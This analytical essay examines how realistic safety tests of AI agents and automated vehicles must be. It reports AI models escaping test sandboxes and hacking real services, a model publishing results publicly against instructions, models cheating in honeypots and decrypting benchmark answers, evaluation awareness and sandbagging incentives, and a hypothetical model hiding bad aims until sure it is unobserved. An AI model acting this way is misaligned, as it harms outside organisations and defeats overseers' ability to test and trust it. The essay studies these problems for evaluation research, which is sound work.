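Giving an unreleased agent live tools removes the need for an accurate simulator, but the agent can leak data or damage systems during the test, which is the harm the test is supposed to predict. Several incidents in 2026 showed that this danger is real.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of model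 activity and found no other cases as serious.

Those four connections were accidental, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to deliberately allow internet access in its security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer provides internet access by default.

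Models can also cause trouble during ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one type of case, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but briefed the White House and notified each agency.

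After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune reported that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, were still on hold in mid-August. Frontier training has since resumed, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that this training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI built offline environments for training and evaluation and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

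These limits are sensible, but they make the tests less like real use. Customers' agents will still browse live websites, which change, fail and contain other people's data. An offline test can only show what an agent does with copies of those sites. Safety measures can also limit what testers learn. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company introduced after the summer's incidents. It ends a test if the model aggressively probes its surroundings or unexpectedly reaches the internet, so testers don't find out whether the model would have stopped by itself.

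Simulation lets testers study such behaviour without harming anyone. For Astra, the AISI built simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake, and had other language models write every tool result. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This is good evidence that clear instructions help, but weaker evidence of how often Astra would attack real targets, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. According to OpenAI, the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

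Testers can partly reproduce real conditions without live access to other people's systems. They can run real software on private servers, such as a working email service with invented accounts. The agent then gets real responses and can do real damage, but only to the testers' own data. Read-only access to outside services is still risky, because a request to read a page can reveal confidential information to whoever runs the site.

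### Tests that are shorter than the job

A test that uses real tools and real conversations is still unrealistic if it ends too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model that can work independently for very long periods. Staff observed some misbehaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured, and the company suspended access to the model.

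Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but after about an hour of attempts, it got out of its sandbox and published them on a public website. A half-hour test would have ended before the model escaped.

The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to do something harmful, even if the risk at each step stays the same. Suppose that risk is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.2 percent for a 20-step test and 18 percent for a 2,000-step job. Testers could correct for this if the risk per step stayed constant, but OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. A rate measured over the first 20 steps may therefore be too low for the last 20,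 and testers can only measure the difference by running long tests.

Long sessions also need to be graded as a whole, because actions that each look acceptable can together produce a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines the whole session as it develops and can pause it. It also turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer. It argues that tests should match real use in length as well as task type.

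Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But the model did not always repeat its earlier actions, partly by chance and partly because engineers could not recreate the original environment exactly. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test the monitor, so engineers should count only the replays in which it misbehaves again.

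## Systems that can tell a test from real use

A realistic test harness can still give a wrong result if the system under test detects it and behaves differently. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests, limited pollution while they ran, and let it rise on the road.

### Volkswagen's two modes

American regulators measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under the wheels while the car stands in a laboratory. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. It described a software "switch" that used four signals to detect a test:

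- the position of the steering wheel
- the car's speed
- how long the engine had been running
- the air pressure

The vehicle's software used inputs that together closely tracked the official test. When they matched, it ran a "dyno calibration" that kept emissions within the law. Otherwise it ran a "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, then rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal level, depending on the type of driving.

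In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road except on some hilly stretches, so the Volkswagens' high readings were probably not caused by faulty instruments.

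Volkswagen recalled cars for a software repair, but California's Air Resources Board found that repaired cars still polluted too much on the road. The board then put a car back on the laboratory rollers and repeatedly drove one phase of the official test schedule. Emissions rose as the test went on, presumably because the repeated phase no longer matched the pattern the software used to detect a test.

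California exposed the fault in a laboratory without improving the physics of the test. The rollers resist the wheels to imitate the car's weight and air drag. Even if that resistance had been perfect, and the engine had worked exactly as hard as on a real road, the steering wheel would still have pointed straight ahead and the speed would still have followed the schedule. The software would still have run the clean mode because of those cues, so the laboratory would only have measured the wrong mode more precisely.

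Turning the steering wheel has almost no physical effect on the engine, so an engineer could reasonably have left it out of an emissions test. Steering mattered only because Volkswagen's software used it to tell a test from real driving.

### Europe's road test

European regulators had started work on a road test in 2011, after measurements showed that diesel cars were exceeding emissions limits in ordinary driving. New car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. The car carries portable instruments that measure its emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, along country roads and on a motorway. Regulators at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later lowered this to 1.43 times. Part of the allowance is there because portable instruments are less precise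 than laboratory ones.

The European Union also introduced a more realistic laboratory schedule in 2017. This made the figures more representative, but software can recognise a fixed schedule just as easily when it is realistic.

Software can also respond to conditions that occur in normal use but are more common in tests. After the scandal, Volkswagen issued an update that fully cleaned the exhaust only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. Europe's old laboratory test ran at 20 to 30 degrees, so neither it nor a road test in mild weather would have revealed the weaker cleaning. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this software was also a defeat device, the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal use.

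### How easily a language model recognises a test

A language model can find signs of a test in the text it receives. Along with their forecasts of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell real ChatGPT conversations, replays of those conversations and six groups of traditional evaluations apart. They used three measures:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished session and classified it as real use or an evaluation.
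- A monitor checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
- Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself.

| Source of the session | Classified as an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
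| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The format cues are failures of observation fidelity, and more realistic tools or files would not remove them.

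Suppose a model used such cues and misbehaved in 10 percent of the conversations it took to be real and never in the others. If it were as accurate as the classifier, it would misbehave in 9.46 percent of real conversations and 9.49 percent of replays, so replays would measure its rate of misbehavior in real conversations almost exactly. In the tests for scheming, it would misbehave about once in 100,000 runs.

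That is close to a worst case, because the classifier was told to look for a test, while a model in the middle of a task may never reason about whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the AIME sessions as tests when asked, but it reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.46 percent of them.

The replays in the table also had an advantage, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the older model's answers might look odd to the new one. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring, because it predicted that the model would show awareness of being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the rate after release was 2.2. But the classifier chose only between real use and an evaluation. A model that knew how replays work could look for other signs, such as a conversation about last month's news.

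### Recognition and response

A test can still be valid when the system recognises it, as long as the system behaves the same way in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* and distinguishes it from *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If Volkswagen's cars had detected the emissions test but kept their exhaust clean on the road too, their test results would have been accurate.

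In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that notices a fictitious company name might remark on it, or it might decide not to delete a file it would otherwise have deleted. Both could count towards the 43 percent, but only the second would make the model look safer than it is.

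One way to measure the response is to change a single cue and keep the rest of the test the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Runs with cheating, original prompt | With the added line |
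|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less even without the line, which could reflect real progress or mean that it sometimes recognised the honeypot unaided. To investigate, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that happened to have exploitable flaws, and the model exploited them. This suggests that its low cheating rate in honeypots may not carry over to other work. The experiments took only a couple of days and cover few tasks, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

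Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Someone who relied on the score would overestimate how well the model finds information when there is no answer file to decrypt.

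### Models that do worse in tests

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that recognizing a test made agents look worse than they are, unlike in the cases so far, where it made systems look better. They studied OpenAI's safety tests for agents, which are long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do about it.

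The researchers compared the agents' success in evaluations with their success in production, meaning real use. They matched each evaluation with production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction, because most real work contains no such decision and comparing overall averages would not have worked. For example, an evaluation might check whether the coding agent that cleans up folders stops when a note forbids changes to a folder. The researchers would compare this with production decisions in which an agent met a similar restriction and either respected it or worked around it.

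All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. The difference was substantial for some models, and largest for those that most often incorrectly stated what the evaluation was testing.

A wrong guess about a test's purpose could lower the score. The agent might find the note, suspect a test and conclude that the testers want to see whether it can finish the job despite obstacles. It would then delete the folder and fail. In real use, it would have no reason to look for a hidden purpose, so it would stop and ask the user. Earlier research by OpenAI describes the same kind of error, in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, however dangerous.

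Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the evaluation:

| Added information | Effect on success in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| This is an evaluation | No significant change |
| The correct objective | A substantial shift |
| An incorrect objective | A substantial shift in the opposite direction |

The experiment shows that a model's idea of the objective can change its score, but not that wrong ideas caused the whole gap between evaluation and production. Two situations can depend on the same distinction and still differ in difficulty, and test designers tend to choose hard cases. If the note in the evaluation is ambiguous while most real notes are plain, the agent will do worse in the evaluation even if it never suspects a test. A small effect is also compatible with a result of "no significant change."

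This result seems to conflict with Fable 5.2's sharp response to one added line. The difference may be due to the models and tasks, or to the wording. The line in the honeypot mentioned a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which reveals the test and also hints at the objective. A version that mentioned only a benchmark would help to separate the two explanations.

These results do not justify treating a harness that lowers a model's score as conservative. The score fell because the models misjudged what the test was for, and a model that judges correctly may do better in the test than in use. The same evaluation could therefore understate one model's safety and overstate its successor's, and a developer who compared the two would see an improvement that does not occur in real use.

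A low score can also lead developers to the wrong fix. If they train the agent on similar tests until it passes, it may learn to respect restrictions, or it may learn to guess what this kind of test measures. Both would raise the score, but only learning to respect restrictions would protect a customer's folder.

### A programmed response and a learned one

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the instructions that detected a test, so investigators could look for them. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes code found in the engine software that compared the car's distance and running time with known test schedules. The language models in these studies, by contrast, learned to reason about tests during training, without anyone writing a comparable instruction.

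OpenAI traced this development in its model o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, o3 mentioned alignment testing in 2 percent of its runs at the start of the stage and 20.6 percent by the end, although the stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased in tasks where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the change.

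Incentives had a clearer effect. In one test, the researchers told o3 that scoring *above* a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In another version, scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version. A model may therefore show much more evaluation awareness in a test where it has something to gain than in a harmless one.

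Unlike Volkswagen's software, o3 did not reliably switch to better behaviour during tests. It reasoned about tests both when it behaved well and when it behaved badly. On one test, its rate of misbehaviour stayed high even as this reasoning increased. Testers therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that awareness of being tested always improves behaviour.

Testers may also be unable to see whether a model recognises a test. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent late in o3's capabilities training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The later training may have taught o3 to behave well for good reasons, or it may have taught it to stop writing down its reasoning about the test. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

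### Whether realism is enough

The replay results suggest that tests based on everyday conversations can be realistic enough that models don't recognise them. But replays seldom include rare and severe dangers, so testers have to invent those situations, and an invented emergency is likely to contain clues that it is a test. Making coding audits more realistic also made no significant difference to cheating in the study by Kissane and colleagues.

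OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test. Besides running fixed evaluations, the company monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. This combination is sensible because an evaluation and a monitor of real use are unlikely to give a model exactly the same clues about whether it is being tested.

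Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a model might behave well whenever it expects somebody to check its actions, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In OpenAI's example, a model working with sensitive data may conclude that the system is less likely to keep records. If the model misbehaves only in that setting, a realistic test in an ordinary setting will miss the misbehavior.

Realistic tests also fail against a model that assumes it is always being tested. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a model with bad aims that behaves well until it is certain it is in real use. To expose it, testers would have to remove every sign of a test and also supply convincing proof of real use.

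Volkswagen's software once worked in a similar way, so a car could drive on the road with low emissions if the software misclassified the signals. According to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, engineers suspected in 2012 that cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on their exhaust systems and caused parts to fail. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when the software detected a test, and they added the steering-wheel signal to detect tests more reliably.

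Brazilek and Ornament propose to create such doubt by making real use look more like a safety test. A model that is waiting for certainty might then never act on its bad aims. The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a risk. If agents make worse decisions when they misjudge the purpose of a test, signs of testing in real use could lead them to make the same mistakes with customers. An agent might also dismiss a genuine warning as part of a test.

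Testers can learn something even from a test that a system can tell from real use, by making a small change that should be irrelevant. California's engineers changed the order of driving on the same rollers, and peralice changed one line while keeping the same task. If such a change alters the system's behaviour, the original score depends on the changed cue and is poor evidence about settings where that cue is absent. An unchanged result is weaker evidence that the score doesn't depend on cues, because testers can vary only the ones they think of. Volkswagen's software checked several cues at once, and a language model may respond to a combination nobody has identified.

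## Correcting a simulator with paired real trials

Changing one cue can show that a test score depends on the harness, but not what the score would be in real use. Testers can estimate that by running some of the same scenarios in the real system. Being able to make this estimate is the best argument against requiring a harness to share the deployed architecture. A harness that leaves out half of the deployed system might be good enough if testers know how far off its results are, just as a cook can use a scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy by subtracting 20 grams.

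Using a simulator could save a lot of time and work. It can run thousands of driving scenarios overnight, while each real trial needs a track, a vehicle and people to set it up. If every run had to include the real car, testers would have to give up most of their runs.

However, a simulator's error is harder to correct than a scale's because it varies between scenarios and testers can estimate it only from a limited number of comparisons with real trials. The correction therefore has its own error, and the method is worth using only if that error is small enough.

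### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a few careful measurements with many automated predictions. In astronomy, for example, people can label a small number of galaxies as spiral or not, and an image-recognition program can label the rest. In a safety test, a real trial corresponds to the human label and a simulated run to the program's guess.

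1. Testers draw scenarios at random from the population that their claim is about.
2. They run *N* of these scenarios in the simulator and calculate the failure rate.
3. They run another *n* scenarios both in the simulator and in the real system. These are the paired trials.
4. For each pair, they count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and subtract the simulated result from the real one.
5. They add the average difference to the simulated failure rate.

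If *S* is a simulated result and *R* a real one, the estimate is:

mean of *S* over *N* runs + mean of (*R* − *S*) over *n* pairs

Suppose the system's failure rate in the simulator is 5 percentage points too low. On average, the first term is then 5 points too low and the second term adds those 5 points back. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the source of the predictions.

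The large set of simulated runs shows whether the paired scenarios were typical. Suppose the system fails in 9 percent of the paired scenarios in simulation, but in only 7 percent of the other simulated scenarios. The paired scenarios were probably harder than average, so the failure rate in the real trials is probably too high. The method therefore subtracts 2 points from it.

The precision depends on two variances:

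variance of the estimate = Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*R* − *S*)/*n*

With real trials alone, the variance would be Var(*R*)/*n*. If *N* is very large, the term Var(*S*)/*N* almost disappears, and simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do. Since Var(*R* − *S*) = Var(*R*) + Var(*S*) − 2 Cov(*R*, *S*), this condition is the same as:

Cov(*R*, *S*) > Var(*S*)/2

The covariance is high when the system tends to fail in the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality. A simulator with the right overall failure rate can still have a low covariance.

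### Two simulators with the same failure rate

Suppose a team has run 100 paired trials and 10,000 further simulated runs. The real system failed in 12 of the pairs. The team could have used either of two simulators, and both have a failure rate of 9 percent in the pairs and in the further runs.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both fail | 8 | 4 |
| Only the real system fails | 4 | 8 |
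| Only the simulated system fails | 1 | 5 |
| Neither fails | 87 | 83 |
| Corrected estimate | 12% | 12% |
| Standard error of the estimate | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Standard error from the real trials alone | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

With simulator A, the difference is +1 in four pairs, −1 in one pair and 0 in the other 95. The average difference is 0.03, so the estimate is 9 + 3 = 12 percent. The variance of the differences is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491. Dividing by 100 pairs gives 0.000491, the real trials' contribution to the variance of the estimate. The 10,000 simulated runs add 0.09 × 0.91/10,000, or about 0.000008. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The team would need about 210 real trials to get the same precision without a simulator.

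With simulator B, the real and simulated results disagree in 13 pairs instead of five. The variance of the differences rises to 0.1291 and the standard error to 3.6 points, which is worse than using no simulator. About 81 real trials without simulation would have given the same precision.

Checking the condition for a gain leads to the same result. Half of the simulated variance is 0.041, and the covariance is 0.069 for simulator A and 0.029 for simulator B, so only simulator A meets the condition. When failures are fairly rare, the condition is roughly that a little more than half of the simulated failures must also occur in the paired real trials. Eight of simulator A's nine failures do, but only four of simulator B's. Real failures that the simulator misses reduce the gain, and enough false alarms turn it into a loss.

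The team can limit the damage by giving the simulator less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic substitutes for human judgement, multiplies every prediction by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and setting it to 0 removes the simulator's effect. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ keeps its variance no greater than with real trials alone. For simulator B, the best λ is about 0.35, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points. Real trials alone give 3.2 points, so simulator B would not be worth much effort. The team also has to estimate the best λ, and it may choose badly if it has few pairs.

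Extra simulated runs cannot make up for a shortage of pairs. If the team ran simulator A a million times instead of 10,000, the standard error would still be 2.2 points, because nearly all of it comes from the 100 pairs.

### A robot arm with and without simulation

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method with two control programs for a robot arm that picks up and places objects. One had learned a single task, moving a tomato to a plate, from 200 demonstrations. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the team had trained further on seven objects.

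To test how well the programs would handle new objects, the team collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. It made a 3D model of each from a single photograph so that it could test the arm on the same object in reality and in simulation. The additional simulated runs used objects from a public library, more than 2,100 of them for π₀. The team scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

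In each analysis, the team used 60 paired results to calculate a confidence interval for the average real score. It then worked out how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without the simulator.

| Program and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | More than 25% |
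| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | More than 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The two tests of π₀ used the same arm, program and simulator. The only difference was that one test left out the hardest of the four object positions. Without that position, the real arm's average score was 0.983, and the simulator could not predict the few small differences that remained among the real scores. The gaps between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so simulation didn't help.

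This is discouraging for safety testing, because a system that is nearly ready for release should rarely fail. As real failures become rarer, the simulator has fewer of them to predict, and even a few false alarms can cancel its benefit. A simulator that cut the number of real trials needed by a quarter early in development may not reduce it at all by the time developers need evidence for a release.

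The measured savings are also smaller than the variance formula suggests. With unlimited simulation, the variances in the table would imply savings of up to 48 percent for the tomato program and 35 percent for π₀ in four positions. Much of the gap probably comes from the stronger guarantee that the team's method provides. Its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the scores have known limits, while the usual formulas rely on large samples. This caution seems justified, because in a check that used a second version of the simulator in place of reality, an alternative method gave intervals that could miss the true average more often than they should.

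Badithela and colleagues also found two ways to make the pairs agree better without more real trials. They used the same random seed in both runs, so that chance choices inside the control program would match. For each real attempt, they also averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different object positions, because a small shift in position can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

The study has a weakness that other testers could easily repeat. The method requires the paired and additional simulated scenarios to come from the same population, but the team took its extra objects from a different collection. Even after the team removed those with no counterpart among the real objects, π₀ scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate for four positions would therefore be about 0.78, but the real trials averaged 0.825. If the claim is about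 objects like the 120 real ones, the correction has made the estimate worse, and a narrower interval around it doesn't help.

### Failures that are too rare to appear in the pairs

Paired trials cannot correct for failures that don't occur in them. Suppose a team runs 300 pairs and never sees the real system fail where the simulated one succeeds. If such failures occurred in 1 percent of scenarios, the chance of seeing none in 300 pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the team can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 percent.

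In general, this limit is about 3/*n*. To show that hidden failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the team would need about 30,000 pairs with no hidden failures. Those pairs would include 30,000 real trials, which would support nearly the same claim without a simulator.

A correction can mislead when failures are so rare that the paired trials may miss them. In the coding agent example, the real adapter caused 2 harmful actions in every 1,000 runs, and none of them appeared with the stub adapter. If the company runs 300 pairs, there is a 55 percent chance that none contains an adapter error. The average difference and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the corrected estimate and its narrow interval are the same as if the company had never checked. A company that finds no disagreements should ignore the narrow interval and report the upper limit of about 1 percent for hidden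 failures.

Testers can do better if they know where the harness is likely to be wrong. Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work concentrate real trials where simulation and reality differ most. Suppose the adapter makes mistakes only with folder names containing spaces, which appear in 5 percent of runs. The adapter's error rate in those runs is then 4 percent, so 300 pairs with such names would reveal about 12 errors. The company would multiply the measured rate by 0.05 to get the rate for all runs. If it found no errors, the upper limit on the rate of this kind of failure across all runs would be 1 percent of 5 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

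This is a large improvement for the same number of trials, but it depends on knowing that the adapter handles all other names correctly. The company could establish that by reading the adapter's code or testing it separately with many names. Paired trials are therefore much more useful to engineers who already understand what the harness replaced.

### Where a correction applies

A measured correction applies only to the system, harness and population of scenarios it was measured on. For the model car's end-to-end program, the correction would have been −100 points on the hard course and +100 points in the unfamiliar room. If testers had mixed the two settings in the same proportions as in use, the average correction would have been right overall but wrong for every individual drive.

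The correction may also no longer hold after developers update the system. Badithela and colleagues note that the variance of the differences depends on both the control program and the task. A new version may exploit a flaw in the simulator that the old version never encountered, or respond better to the real sensor. Developers can reuse the harness but should run new paired trials. OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with ChatGPT's behaviour after release measures the error for a model already in use, so it is only a guide to the error for the next model.

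The real trial in each pair must match deployment in the respects that matter to the claim. If engineers correct a driving simulator using trials on a closed track, the corrected results predict how the car would do on the track, which may differ from how it would do on the road. For the coding agent, the company can run the real adapter on a disposable copy of a customer's files. This exposes the adapter's errors without harming the customer.

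Finally, the method estimates an average, but many safety claims are about particular dangers. An average failure rate of 1 percent could mean that a car fails 1 percent of the time in every kind of situation, or that it fails every time a child runs out from behind a van. To test for particular dangers, testers need enough pairs for each one.

### The European credibility assessment

Vehicle regulators have broadly accepted the argument for measurement. The annex on simulation in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) does not list the parts of a car that every test must contain. It asks the manufacturer to show how well its simulation tools match reality, and the result of this *credibility assessment* determines what the tools may be used for. The assessment works roughly like this:

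1. The manufacturer describes the tools, the purpose of the test and the assumptions behind it, and justifies the error it will tolerate.
2. It assesses how serious the consequences would be if the simulation were wrong. Some tools need a full assessment, while others need none.
3. It compares simulated results with real ones, using measures such as the detection rate, the car's position over time or the moment when it starts to brake.
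4. It estimates the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, then calculates how much uncertainty these cause in the results.
5. It records the evidence in a "simulation handbook" that accompanies the exact version of the software.

The approval authority reviews this evidence and may run its own physical tests. The rules also cover the people involved, because a team can draw wrong conclusions from a good simulator if it doesn't know the simulator's limits. The manufacturer must explain why it trusts the teams that validate and use the tools, but the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of their expertise with its own.

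The annex sets no maximum error and no minimum number of comparisons. That flexibility is reasonable for rules that cover everything from tyre models to simulated lidar, but it leaves a lot to the authority's judgment. For instance, the rules allow measures of how similar two sets of results are overall. Simulators A and B would look equally good by such a measure, since both have a failure rate of 9 percent against a real rate of 12 percent. An authority could tell them apart by asking for the four counts in the table of pairs, which the manufacturer could supply without further trials if it had run the pairs.

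Another provision requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the tools "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No set of comparisons can guarantee that, but the manufacturer can make it more plausible by explaining why the untested scenarios involve the same physics and sensors as the tested ones, and by using the simulator only under conditions close to those it has checked.

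Besides simulation, the regulation lists physical tests, such as stopping for a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h. A manufacturer that simulates the same tests gets paired trials with little extra work. These trials are too few to reveal rare failures, but they could expose a large error in the simulator.

Once a vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and submit a broader report every year. The annual report must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with its pre-release assessment. This reporting can reveal failures that were too rare for any test programme to find, but only after people have been exposed to them.

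The EU's small-series scheme has kept that exposure small by limiting manufacturers to registering 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission wants to lift the limit first for automated valet parking, where cars drive themselves at up to 30 km/h in parking areas. Starting there makes sense because slow cars can stop quickly and situations vary less than on public roads.

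### The new UN rules

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel texts on automated driving in June 2026. There are two because countries belong to different agreements on vehicle rules and have different systems for approving vehicles. Neither text is yet a worldwide legal requirement:

- The *Global Technical Regulation* was established on 24 June with the votes of twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each party to the agreement is now expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law. A party that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. NHTSA is the US road safety agency.
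- The *UN Regulation* is still a draft, with the provisional number 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts put less weight on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft global text by the law firm Sidley, reports that authorities would judge whether the test environment was suitable and could require more testing.

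According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the engineer Elliot London, the draft would have required manufacturers to document the sources of uncertainty in their simulations and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. It set no level of fidelity, but the quality of the simulation had to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit from strict requirements. Still, the duty to explain discrepancies is valuable. A statistical correction can adjust for an error that nobody understands, but engineers need an explanation to judge whether it will be larger in rain or at higher speed.

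London suggests that the rules avoid a specific accuracy threshold because simulation quality is hard to measure and compare. A simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, so a single score for the product would mean little. An industry group at the standards body ASAM is working on common measures. If these measures compare real and simulated results scenario by scenario, they will also show whether a simulator can reduce the number of real trials.

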